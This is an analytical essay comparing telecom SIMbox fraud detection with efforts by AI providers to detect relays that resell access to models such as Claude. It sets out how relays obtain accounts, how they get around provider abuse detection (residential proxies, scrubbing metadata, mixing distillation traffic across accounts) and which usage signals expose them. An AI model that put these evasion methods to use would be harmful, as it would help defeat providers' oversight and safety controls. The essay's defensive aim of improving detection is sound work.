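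The experiment only modestly supports this advice. With a call every seven minutes, naive cards blended in better as their number grew. With a call every two minutes, however, even 200 naive cards stood out, and precision never fell below 0.96. In the table, going from 50 naive cards to 200 lowered the random forest's recall from 0.94 to 0.88 but raised the boosted trees' recall from 0.96 to 0.99.

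When 200 cards shared 206 calls a day, or about one call each, the neural network still caught 99% of the naive cards. Low volume is evidently not enough to hide cards that all stay in one place and call at any hour. A fraudster would probably need to combine extra cards with some other disguise, and the researchers did not test every such combination. No one seems to have worked out which combination would be most profitable. In *FraudZen Hackathon*, Kouam (2024) offered the cost-efficiency of SIMbox strategies to students as a research project.

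If extra SIM cards are the cheapest way to disguise a SIMbox, an operator can make them harder to get. Kouam and colleagues recommend stricter rules for obtaining cards and watching new ones more closely. Such rules are hard to enforce. Ethio telecom limits how many numbers a customer may have, but Welay notes that people can get around the limit with counterfeit identities. The security team of Nigeria's telecom regulator, NCC-CSIRT (2025), warned operators to assume that criminals can rent phone numbers at scale. The warning followed a European police operation against a SIM-farm network whose customers had created more than 49 million fake online accounts.

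### The cost of appearing to move

Movement was the most useful evidence for detecting SIMboxes. Adding location features improved detection, especially precision, while adding features about social contacts made little difference. The improvement was greatest against SIMboxes that imitated subscribers' traffic but stayed in one place.

Realistic movement is hard to imitate because SIMboxes are bulky and need an internet connection. Cards that share a gateway also move together, which ordinary people rarely do. The simulated fraudster avoided this by putting only two cards on each gateway and moving the gateways by car between home and work. A SIMbox with 200 cards would need 100 gateways to do the same.

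Fraudsters can fake movement more cheaply by using software to connect a SIM card to gateways in different places at different times. This works because the SIM bank holding the card can be far from the gateway. In the call records, the card seems to travel although it never leaves the bank. *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) says that this costs the fraudster nothing, which seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that movement needs costly hardware. The two can both be partly true, because switching a card between gateways is free once the fraudster has gateways in several places, but giving many cards separate and believable routes takes more gateways.

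*SigN* also describes a way to detect these SIMboxes. When a phone joins a network, the network sends it a challenge that only the SIM card can answer. In an ordinary phone the card is a few millimetres away, but in a SIMbox with a remote SIM bank the challenge and the answer have to cross the internet, which takes longer.

The researchers measured this delay on a 4G test network. Ordinary phones took 58 to 85 milliseconds on average to return the answer. SIMboxes with remote cards took 2,123 milliseconds for one manufacturer and 1,640 for the other. SIMboxes with cards in the gateway took about 71 milliseconds, which is within the range for phones, so the method cannot find them. The researchers leave those to call-record detectors because, they argue, cards that never move are easier to catch that way.

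Manufacturers could shorten the delay but not remove it, because the standard requires two round trips between the card and the radio module. Over a typical internet link within one country, these would add about 115 milliseconds, leaving a much smaller gap between SIMboxes and ordinary phones. In a road test near Paris, some messages to an ordinary phone also took around 200 milliseconds. *SigN* therefore uses many measurements taken at random times over a day, rather than a single slow response.

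The researchers base their claim of near-perfect accuracy on a statistical test that compares the average delays of the two groups. An operator cannot work out from a clear difference in averages how many ordinary phones it would wrongly flag. The researchers recommend further tests on live networks, where delays may vary more than in a laboratory.

### Longer observation as a defence

The results on imitation are evidence against using the short observation windows that Hagos and Tesfaye tried. When Kouam and colleagues lengthened the observation period from one day to seven, both the neural network and the random forest became clearly better at finding 200 SIM cards that fully imitated ordinary subscribers. The neural network improved substantially after five days.

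This is probably because people's days differ in ways that are hard to fake. A card that makes four daytime calls and travels to work looks normal on Monday, but less normal if it does much the same every day, including Sunday. Kouam and colleagues expect periods longer than a week to help more, but they did not test any. Welay also got the best results from monthly records, rather than daily or four-hour ones, but did not set out to test imitation.

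The delay matters less for a SIMbox that fully imitates subscribers, because it refuses most of its calls and so costs the operator less each day. Kouam and colleagues suggest adding up the evidence daily, which would let an operator block naive cards quickly and keep watching the doubtful ones.

Long observation works less well against a fraudster with a large supply of SIM cards. A card that makes one call a day leaves only about seven calls in a week's records, and one that the fraudster discards after three days never has a week of records.

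## Who resells access to AI models, and why

SIMbox operators have to route many people's traffic through accounts built for fewer. The first premise of the argument from analogy is that AI relays must do the same, but relays get their accounts from several sources and earn their margin in several ways, not all of which require this crowding.

### The supply chain

Qian describes a trade of specialists, most of whom handle one or two steps and never deal directly with the rest of the chain. Account merchants register Anthropic accounts in bulk or buy existing ones. They rely on SMS platforms for the foreign phone numbers that sign-up requires, and on card merchants for a way to pay from inside China. Reverse engineers study Anthropic's software to find out when its abuse detection has changed. The relay operator runs the server and the billing, and replaces accounts before Anthropic flags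 them. Some of the relay's customers are secondary sellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it in small portions on shopping sites such as Taobao.

Account merchants reuse email addresses and identity details left over from earlier cryptocurrency and online-shopping businesses, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*. They pay with cards loaded with USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. Another kind of trader replaces accounts within 24 hours of Anthropic closing them.

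*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) separates account pools from the relays that resell access to them. Relays buy access from a pool of dozens or hundreds of accounts and compete for customers on price. Many operators run both a relay and a pool. When different operators run them, a single account can carry requests from the customers of several relays, and the pool can keep operating after one relay is shut down.

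No one has a reliable count of the sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* opens with an office building in Beijing's Haidian District where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Several later reports repeat that occupant's figure. Estimates for all of China range from thousands of sellers to tens of thousands.

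Most sellers are hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues looked up the operators of 17 relays that academic researchers had used. Fifteen were individuals who did not openly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. Four of the relays had closed by the time the paper came out.

### Prices in 2026

In Qian's study, resellers usually charge 1 yuan for usage that would cost $1 from Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, an 86% discount.

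Lenhard reports even lower prices. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays he tracks have median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of use. At seven yuan to the dollar, each dollar spent buys about $55 of use. Lenhard's article mistakenly gives the rate as 13 cents of use for each dollar spent, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic.

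These are advertised prices from the cheap end of the market, published on the blog of Vectoral, a security vendor. The amount a customer pays also depends on the relay's own token count. When Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official API, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the API did. A relay that overcounts can advertise a large discount and recover some of it by billing for the extra tokens.

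Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, and ten charged the official price or more. People pay these prices because they can't buy from the provider.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 relays surveyed accept cryptocurrency. The share of customers who pay this way could be much smaller than 40%. The paper also finds that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. Chainalysis acknowledges that it cannot confirm from the data why payments rise, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

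### Where the margin comes from

In the best-documented method, a relay splits a flat-price subscription, such as Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, among several dozen customers and gives each an hourly quota of tokens. A flat price makes sense for a provider if most subscribers use much less than their limit. The relay uses the quota that a typical subscriber would leave unused, and the provider pays for the extra computing. The provider loses less than the API price of those tokens, because many of the relay's customers would never have paid that price. Some relays also buy unused quota from people who keep using their own accounts.

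Other relays use free credits and discounts. Qian reports that Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of credit, which account merchants collect by registering accounts in bulk. The provider then gives away computing without gaining the new customers it was meant to attract. Relays also use corporate and educational discounts.

People can also resell free access through websites and apps. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn such access into an API. Together the projects draw on 64 services, and 93% of them were created in 2026. The count includes projects that serve only their owner's software, so not all are resale businesses. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 50 restrict redistribution and 48 restrict account sharing.

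Some of these projects use products that have little to do with AI. Chipotlai Max, for example, sends coding requests through the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Chipotle presumably pays for the tokens. The model's supplier sees only more traffic from a genuine customer and has no fraudulent account to find.

Stolen cards and keys cost a relay almost nothing. When the holder of a stolen card disputes the charge, the provider loses the payment after it has done the computing. Lenhard also describes people who use their own card and then dispute the charges, and others who open accounts with prepaid cards that hold only a limited sum. Qian could not establish what share of accounts depends on stolen cards.

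With a stolen API key, the account belongs to someone else, and either the owner pays the bill or the provider writes it off. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), relays often use keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a relay that resold stolen keys for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its customers made deepfake images of people without their consent, and Microsoft sued the operators in December 2024.

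A relay can also pay full price. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a second-hand summary of The Information's reporting, says that resellers sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business through shell companies they have set up in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. The relay's margin is then its markup over the official price, plus any discount for a large contract.

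The remaining income comes from the relay's own customers. A relay can substitute a cheaper model for the one they paid for, and independent audits have found evidence of this. It can also keep and sell copies of the requests and answers. Records of coding sessions are valuable for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) because they contain real engineering problems and worked solutions.

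Sources disagree about how much relays earn from these logs. Several Chinese developers say that relays sell cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian reported this claim in May 2026 but could not verify that relays were systematically selling logs. A commentary in Lawfare calls the logs a "by-product".

Anthropic's September report provides some evidence of a trade in logs. According to the report, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries that kept records. Anthropic also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran a relay through a shell company not obviously linked to MiniMax. The relay offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it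 up to collect training data. These are a competitor's accusations against two companies. Even if both are correct, most relays may still earn more from selling access than from selling logs.

### Who buys resold access

Most customers seem to want the models for ordinary work. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, along with companies that use a relay for internal tasks or build its API into their own products. CNAS also describes a broad base of developers and researchers, and reports that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has made more than 50,000 transactions. Claude is especially popular with programmers, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*.

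The best figures come from academic research. Zhang and colleagues examined the papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one relay. They then searched elsewhere for the same relay addresses and found 187 papers that had used one of the 17 services, most of them by authors in places such as China where the official models are restricted. Researchers who publish their code are easy to study, so we can't infer from these figures what share of all customers are academics.

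A minority of customers want training data for distillation, but they may account for a large share of the traffic. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It also found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's requests had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers. No one has published a breakdown of relay traffic by customer type.

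Relays also serve criminals. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps with invented users and got its access to Claude largely through relay networks. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these apps in two weeks. This one relay customer generated far more traffic than a single subscription could carry.

### Middlemen the provider knows about

A cloud platform can resell a model without passing on any usage records. When a company uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, its requests go to Amazon instead of Anthropic. Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Amazon is therefore much better placed than Anthropic to detect a relay that opens a Bedrock account.

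An aggregator such as OpenRouter sends requests to the provider under its own credentials, so its traffic looks much like a relay's. The traffic combines requests made at all hours by many unrelated people whom the provider cannot identify. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's monthly tokens in May 2026.

Sources disagree about how closely aggregators are tied to providers. Qian says legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under transparent enterprise agreements. CNAS says aggregators have no formal relationship with providers that would give them a reason to stop distillation, and warns that a Chinese company's requests sent through OpenRouter look like any others. In either case, the provider knows the account belongs to OpenRouter and can ask OpenRouter for information.

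Lenhard found that nearly all the relays he examined run on one of two free programs, one-api and new-api. Ordinary companies use the same programs for their internal gateways, so the software doesn't show whether an operator is legitimate either. Lenhard considers an operator illegitimate if they load the program with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resell access against the provider's terms.

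Phone companies solve the equivalent problem for calling cards by agreement with the card companies. An operator knows which access numbers belong to a card company, so it can exempt them from its search for SIMboxes, much as Murynets and colleagues removed known network probes. An AI provider can likewise keep a list of authorised intermediaries. But a shell company that has an enterprise agreement and pays its bills may well be on that list. To identify it, the provider would have to discover that the company lied about its customers.

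### What the provider loses when the relay pays

A SIMbox always costs an operator money, but a provider loses no revenue to a relay that pays full API prices. The relay may even bring in money from people the provider refuses to sell to, so the provider's reasons for stopping it are not about payment.

One reason people resell access is that AI companies restrict where their models can be used. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ban on using Claude and ChatGPT in China to the companies themselves. CNAS explains that, as of June 2026, the US Commerce Department did not treat access to a model through an API as an item under export control. Chainalysis is therefore misleading when it writes that the US government bars people in China from using these models and describes relays as a way around export controls. Besides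 restricting access by location, Anthropic has since September 2025 excluded any business more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that business operates.

Anthropic also wants to know who is behind a dangerous request. In one case from its September report, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The customer drafting the grant application used it for about an hour. If this had been a personal account, Anthropic could have looked at what else the same person had asked. In a relay's account, that person's other requests are mixed with those of strangers or spread over other accounts. Banning the account cuts off all its customers without identifying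 the one who made the dangerous request.

Distillation gives the provider a commercial reason to turn down customers who pay full price. CNAS argues that the provider loses more by helping a competitor build a better model than it earns from the tokens. The provider also loses control over safety, because the restrictions it trained into its own model do not carry over to the copy.

These motives call for different detectors. A provider that wants to limit the cost of divided subscriptions only needs to find accounts that use far more than they pay for. To enforce a regional ban, it has to find a relay in Shanghai even if the relay's account is profitable and carries little traffic.

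### Which relays have to crowd their accounts

The premise is strongest for divided subscriptions. A $200 plan costs about 1,400 yuan. If the relay charges 1 yuan per dollar of use, it has to sell $1,400 worth of use from each plan every month to break even. If a typical customer uses $50 worth a month, that takes 28 customers. The relay could give each customer a separate plan, but it would have to charge at least 1,400 yuan to cover the cost, so it couldn't offer a discount.

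This method doesn't easily explain Lenhard's lowest price, 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At that price, a relay would have to get about $11,000 worth of usage out of a $200 plan to recover its cost. Unless the plan's limits allow that much, the relay must be using free or stolen accounts, overcounting tokens, substituting models or earning money from logs.

A relay that uses free credits spreads one customer over many accounts, the opposite of crowding. If each account has $5 of credit, a customer who uses $50 worth in a month goes through ten accounts. Each one looks like the account of a newcomer who tried the model and left. Hou and colleagues found code for choosing or rotating accounts on 304 of the 1,588 routes they traced to free services.

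It is harder to tell whether an API account is serving more people than it was built for, because one account may legitimately serve thousands. A shell company that pays by the token and passes requests from a thousand programmers to Anthropic uses its account just as a chatbot company would. A stolen key adds strangers' requests to its owner's, which may appear as a sudden increase but need not make the account unusual among API accounts. A relay that pays with a stolen card has a reason to use the account heavily before the provider closes it. This may produce a burst of traffic, but the account still has no natural limit of one person.

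Even for subscriptions, the premise is weaker when a relay profits from logging its customers' data, because it can then afford to lose money on access and put fewer people on each account. The same is true of a company that wants the outputs for itself. For example, Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a relay network of 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which is fewer than many individual subscribers send.

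## Which call-record signals carry over to AI accounts

The second premise of the argument from analogy is that a relay leaves a trace in the provider's records when it puts dozens of customers on one account. Without that trace, a detector can't find the account. Of the several traces a SIMbox leaves in call records, some have close counterparts in AI usage records and others have none. Most of those that carry over work better on subscription accounts than on API accounts.

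### What an AI provider can record

A provider has to log certain facts about each request to check the customer's credential, run the model and send a bill. It can also log other facts that arrive with the request. The table lists the main fields and how a relay can alter each one.

| Field | What the provider can log | How a relay can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request arrived and when the answer ended | By delaying requests, which makes its service slower |
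| Account and key | The paying customer and the credential | By choosing among the accounts and keys in its pool |
| Network address | The internet address that sent the request | By renting a proxy |
| Client software | The program's name and version, as stated in the request | By writing a different name |
| Model | The model that answered | By requesting a different model from the one its customer chose |
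| Tokens in and out | The length of the prompt and of the answer | By changing the text |
| Cached context | How much of the prompt the provider had recently processed | By choosing which account receives each request |
| Payment | The plan, the card or invoice, and the billing country | By using someone else's card or a shell company |
| Content | The messages, instructions, list of tools and answer | By rewriting any part of the request before forwarding it |

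The cell in a call record comes from the phone network's own equipment, so a SIMbox can appear in another part of the city only if it has a gateway there. An AI provider also measures time and tokens itself, but these fields show how much work an account does rather than how many people use it. The client software and the content reveal more about the users, but the sender supplies both, so a relay can change them.

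A model retains nothing between requests, so software that continues a conversation normally resends the whole conversation with the new message at the end. The provider can store its processing of the earlier text for a short time, as cached context, and charge less when the same text is sent again. Its records then include how much of each prompt it reused.

Some APIs also have an optional field for a code that stands for one end user. A chatbot company can use it to show the provider which requests came from the same person without naming them. A relay can leave the field empty or send the same code every time.

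These records can reveal a lot when the sender does little to clean them. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers, partly by using network addresses and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt). Anthropic used the metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It does not specify which fields identified them, presumably so that others don't learn what to remove.

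### Who holds the records

The company that built the model does not always have all these fields. If a relay opens an account on Amazon's Bedrock to access Claude, Amazon has the payment details, network addresses and usage history, and Anthropic does not. A phone operator similarly lacks the equivalent records when a SIMbox uses a rival network's SIM cards.

Anthropic says relays spread their accounts across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. However good a detector is, it can therefore miss part of a relay's traffic if it uses only Anthropic's records. In some of the February cases, industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed Anthropic's findings.

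An aggregator such as OpenRouter knows which customer sent each request, but the provider sees only the aggregator's account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US government advisory, warns that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users and describes this as a way to avoid detection. But an aggregator that sends requests under its own credentials has no need to pass on each customer's address, so leaving it out isn't evidence of bad intent.

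Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not retain their prompts and answers. The provider still keeps the token counts it needs for billing. It can examine the content while it handles a request, but it can't go back to earlier prompts once an account looks suspicious. A content-based detector for these accounts would have to compute its features as requests arrive and store only the results, if the contract allows it.

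### The signals one by one

The table translates the main telecom signals. The last two columns give a verdict for each kind of account.

| Signal in call records | Closest measure for an AI account | Subscription account | API account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many SIM cards on one device | Devices or software installations using one account | Good against shared passwords, poor against a relay server | Does not carry over |
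| Fixed location | Number and type of network addresses | Weak | Does not carry over |
| Far more outgoing than incoming calls | None | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |
| Many different people called | Unrelated projects or subjects in the prompts | Good, if the provider may read the prompts | Weak |
| Night activity | Hours of use, compared with the customer's time zone | Weak | Does not carry over |
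| Short gaps between calls | Conversations in progress at the same time | Moderate | Weak |
| Recently opened account | Account age, and time taken to reach the usage limit | Moderate | Weak |

**SIM cards per device.** The American detector of 2014 depended heavily on this count.

A plain API request has no hardware identity. It consists of a key, some settings and the text, and any computer with the key can send it. A company may run its software on a hundred servers that all use one key, and cloud platforms routinely replace those servers with new ones. Even if the provider could count the machines, it could not infer how many people are behind the account, because the count depends on how the company runs its software.

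Subscriptions are more promising because people normally use them through the provider's own website, phone app or coding program, which can store a code identifying the browser or installation. The provider can then count the installations on each account and look for accounts with many, whereas SIMbox detection looks for many accounts on one device.

Counting the installations on an account works if 28 people sign in with the same password, because each uses a separate installation, but not if they all send their requests through a relay's server. Only the relay then contacts the provider, and it can attach the same installation code to every request it forwards. Fraudsters can also disguise a SIMbox's device identity, as Dissanayake pointed out, but a relay only has to change a line of text.

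**Location.** A SIMbox stands out because it stays in one place, while phones move around with their owners. Servers also stay in one place, so a fixed address is normal for an API account.

Over a week, a personal subscription might connect from a home, an office and a mobile network. One that always connects from the same data centre is slightly unusual, but some programmers work on rented servers. If an account connects from many IP addresses within an hour, that suggests people are sharing it. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a person's traffic through another company's servers, can also produce this pattern.

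A relay can also change its IP address much more cheaply than a SIMbox can appear to move. It can rent a residential proxy and give each account a stable home IP address in a country where the provider does business.

The balance between outgoing and incoming calls was one of the strongest signs of a SIMbox, but it doesn't carry over to AI accounts. The customer sends every request and the provider only answers, so no account has an equivalent of incoming calls.

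The ratio of input tokens to output tokens depends on the task, not on how many people use the account, so it can't replace the ratio of incoming to outgoing calls. A coding program may send a long file and receive a three-line correction, while a person who asks for a story sends one line and receives several pages. Thirty programmers sharing an account would have the same ratio as one programmer doing the same kind of work.

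**Night activity** is a modest signal for phones and a weaker one for AI accounts, partly because of agents. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task of many steps without waiting for a person after each one. A programmer can start several agents in the evening and check the results in the morning. A company whose software serves customers in many countries may also use the model at any hour.

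The hours of use are still somewhat useful as a signal if the provider compares them with the customer's stated location. An account registered in Los Angeles whose busiest hours match the working day in Shanghai may belong to a relay, but the customer may also work at night or run agents while asleep.

**Gaps between calls.** An AI account can handle several requests at once, so the number of simultaneous conversations is a better measure than the gap between requests. One person can't type in nine chats at once but can easily run nine agents.

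**Account age** carries over more directly. A relay keeps replacing accounts the provider closes, so many of its accounts are young. But legitimate customers also start with new accounts, and relays can buy existing ones from account merchants, so age is more useful combined with how fast use grows.

### What the content adds

The prompts give an AI provider several signals that have no telecom equivalent.

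Coding programs are especially informative because they often send the model a description of the user's computer, such as the operating system and the full path of the project folder, which commonly includes the person's username. A detector could count the different usernames and unrelated projects on each account over a week. This is the closest equivalent to counting the SIM cards on a device, because it counts the people or machines behind one account.

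The order of requests can also help show whether an account is shared. A person working alone tends to work on one project for a while before moving to the next. When many people share an account, their requests are interleaved, so a question about a payroll program may come between two about a video game. A lone programmer with several agents also produces interleaved requests, but the projects usually share a user name, a style or some code.

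Language is a weaker clue. A mixture of languages on a personal subscription might mean several users, or one user who translates for a living. A relay whose customers are all in China may have almost no mixture. Chinese prompts on an account with an American address might then help the provider enforce a regional ban, but millions of Chinese speakers live in countries where it sells access.

Relays can remove some of this evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade report on the joint advisory, lists automated removal of metadata among the techniques the agencies attribute to Chinese developers. A relay could replace every user name with the same invented one and every folder with a neutral label. The projects themselves are harder to disguise, because the model needs the code to work on it. If the relay changes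 the code, its customers get worse answers or answers that don't fit their files.

A provider may also be able to detect careless cleaning. If a request is labeled as coming from the provider's own coding program but lacks the description the program always sends, the provider has reason to suspect that something altered the request on the way.

Detectors for distillation and for relays need to use content differently. Anthropic describes distillation traffic as massive, repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, such as coding or step-by-step reasoning. Its example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. Traffic from a relay with many ordinary customers instead covers a wide mixture of unrelated subjects.

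When a relay carries both kinds of traffic, each can make the other harder to detect. If 900 of an account's 1,000 requests follow one template, the repetition is obvious. If a relay spreads those 900 evenly over ten accounts that each carry 910 unrelated requests, the template makes up only 9% of each account's traffic. Anthropic found this kind of mixing in the proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

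### Broken caching

The way a relay spreads conversations across its accounts can also reveal it. Suppose a programmer has a long conversation with a model, and the relay sends each new request to the least busy account. Providers normally keep each customer's cache separate, so when a request moves to a different account, it can't reuse what the previous account's request stored, and the provider has to process the whole conversation again.

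The account then reuses little of its input, although long conversations like the ones it carries normally reuse most of theirs. Some conversations also begin in the middle in its records, with a tenth message but no earlier request containing the first nine.

Ordinary use can produce both signals. A cache can expire while someone is at lunch, and a company may switch to another provider's model partway through a conversation. A well-run relay can avoid the problem by keeping each conversation on one account, and has reason to, since uncached text costs more. Broken caching is therefore likely to expose badly configured relays more often than well-run ones.

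### The indicators in the joint advisory

Advisory AA26-251A of 8 September 2026 is the US government's main public guidance on this kind of detection. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and single out three patterns of use.

One recommended signal to monitor is the ratio between what a subscriber pays and what the account uses. It fits the economics of a subscription divided among several users, and it is easy to compute from billing records without reading prompts.

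New accounts that immediately run at their maximum are another indicator. A new subscriber usually takes time to find uses for the model, whereas a relay already has customers waiting. A relay operator who expects to lose the account soon also has reason to use it heavily from the start.

The remaining pattern is throughput (traffic per unit of time) on the scale of a large company. The advisory says Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. An account meant for one person would then handle a department's work.

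Trade reports on the advisory mention further signs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports single accounts being used from many addresses. SecureWorld adds frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The switching could come from a relay whose customers prefer different models, or from a program that uses a cheap model for easy steps and an expensive one for hard steps.

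The agencies focus on distillation by Chinese developers and consider relays mainly as one route to it, but their indicators can't distinguish the two. When a team within a company shares one subscription, many people use the same account, as they do with a relay. SecureWorld reports that StepFun, a Chinese developer, gave its staff access through a pool of accounts and spread their sessions evenly across them. A provider might see heavy use on each account but be unable to tell from the volume whether the users were one company's employees or a relay's paying customers.

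### Why most of the indicators need a subscription

An AI subscription is meant for one person, so the provider can compare the account's records with what one person might plausibly do. Phone companies could judge prepaid SIM cards by a similar standard.

An API account has no such standard. The customer pays for every token, so the ratio of usage to payment is the same for a relay, a chatbot company and a student. Providers hope to sell traffic on the scale of a large company. A new API account may reach its maximum on the first day because its owner has moved a finished product from a competitor. If requests arrive from many addresses, the owner may have servers in several regions.

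The provider could use the customer's own description in place of the missing standard. If a company says at signup that it runs a support chatbot for a furniture shop, the provider can check whether the prompts are about furniture. The provider can also look for sudden changes, because an account whose key has been stolen may begin to send prompts in new languages and on new subjects. Both methods compare an account with its own description or history instead of with other accounts. A relay can defeat the first method by describing itself as a general-purpose assistant.

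### One week of records from three accounts

In this invented example, a provider charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million input tokens read from its cache, and $25 per million output tokens. It also sells a $200 monthly subscription, or about $46 a week.

Account A is a subscription that a relay divides among 28 programmers in China. Its billing address is in Los Angeles, and the relay sends all the account's traffic through one residential proxy there. Account B is on the same plan and is used by one programmer in Los Angeles, who runs four agents overnight. Account C is an API account that a small American company uses for a chatbot that answers questions about its products.

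The value of account A's usage comes from its token counts. It sent 7,000 requests with an average of 30,000 input tokens, or 210 million in total. The provider found 80% of them, or 168 million, in its cache:

- cached input: 168 × $0.50 = $84
- other input: 42 × $5 = $210
- output: 1.4 × $25 = $35

The total is $329, about seven times the $46 the relay paid for the week. The same calculation gives the values for the other accounts.

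| Feature over one week | A: shared subscription | B: lone programmer | C: company's API account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Input tokens | 210 million | 480 million | 180 million |
| Share of input found in cache | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Output tokens | 1.4 million | 4.8 million | 18 million |
| Value at API prices | $329 | $468 | $864 |
| Value divided by amount paid | 7 | 10 | 1 |
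| Input tokens per output token | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| Hours with at least one request, out of 168 | 126 | 154 | 168 |
| Requests between midnight and 6 a.m. in Los Angeles | 42% | 45% | 10% |
| Network addresses | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Conversations active in the busiest ten minutes | 9 | 5 | 140 |
| User names in folder paths | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated projects | 41 | 4 | 1 |
| Languages in the prompts | 2 | 1 | 9 |
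| Age of account | 12 days | 8 months | 14 months |
| Time from opening to first reaching the limit | 1 day | 5 weeks | No fixed limit |

A rule that compares usage with payment would flag a programmer who runs agents sooner than a relay that resells one account to 28 people. The agents work through the night and send long prompts, while each of the relay's customers uses the model for only a few hours a week. If the relay's 7,000 weekly requests took 20 seconds each and ran one after another, they would finish in about 39 hours, leaving the account idle for most of the week.

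Hours of use also rank the accounts in the wrong order. The company's chatbot never stops, the programmer's agents rarely do, and the relay's account is quiet for 42 hours because most of its customers sleep at about the same time. Night activity hardly separates the relay's account from the programmer's. Both are busy from midnight to 6 a.m. in Los Angeles, which in summer is 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Shanghai.

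The relay has the fewest network addresses because its server routes its customers' connections through one proxy. If the 28 customers had signed in directly with a shared password, the provider would probably have recorded at least 28 addresses, and the number of addresses would have been one of the clearest signals in the table.

Account age and the time taken to reach the limit point to A, but they would also point to a programmer who had subscribed 12 days earlier with a project ready to run. A has more active conversations than B, though the programmer could reverse that by starting six more agents.

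The numbers of user names and unrelated projects distinguish the two subscriptions far better than any other signal. A limit of ten user names a week would flag A but not B, whose two names come from a laptop and a rented server. If the relay replaced all the names with one, the provider could still compare the projects, but would have to judge whether 41 pieces of software could plausibly belong to one person.

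A's cached share looks healthy because this relay keeps each conversation on one account. If the relay scattered requests across accounts and the cached share fell to 20%, the same number of tokens would be worth $896 instead of $329. Assuming the plan's limits follow API prices, the relay would use up its quota almost three times as fast.

None of these limits works for account C, which has the most requests, the longest hours, the most simultaneous conversations and the most languages, all for ordinary business reasons. Unlike a relay's prompts, its prompts involve a single project and contain no user names, but only because it runs a chatbot with a narrow purpose. If the company sold a coding assistant instead, its prompts would contain hundreds of user names and unrelated projects, as a relay's do.

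## Why varied legitimate use produces false alarms

A private phone customer makes one call at a time and has to sleep, which limits how much usage can vary between ordinary customers. AI accounts have no such limit. One customer may ask for a recipe on a Sunday while another runs software that sends a million requests overnight, and both are using the service as intended. Premise 3 of the analogy, that legitimate customers rarely look like relays, is therefore much harder to defend for AI than for phones.

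### How much AI use varies

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from Alibaba's cloud service for running AI models, where a "client" can be one person or a whole application, such as a chatbot. Over 48 hours, 29 of the 2,412 clients of one small model sent 90% of its requests. The average client in that group sent about 740 times as many requests as the average client outside it. If an average phone customer makes five calls a day, someone making 740 times as many would place more than two calls a minute around the clock.

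The same study covers DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its traffic was less concentrated, but 10 of its 25,913 clients still sent half the requests.

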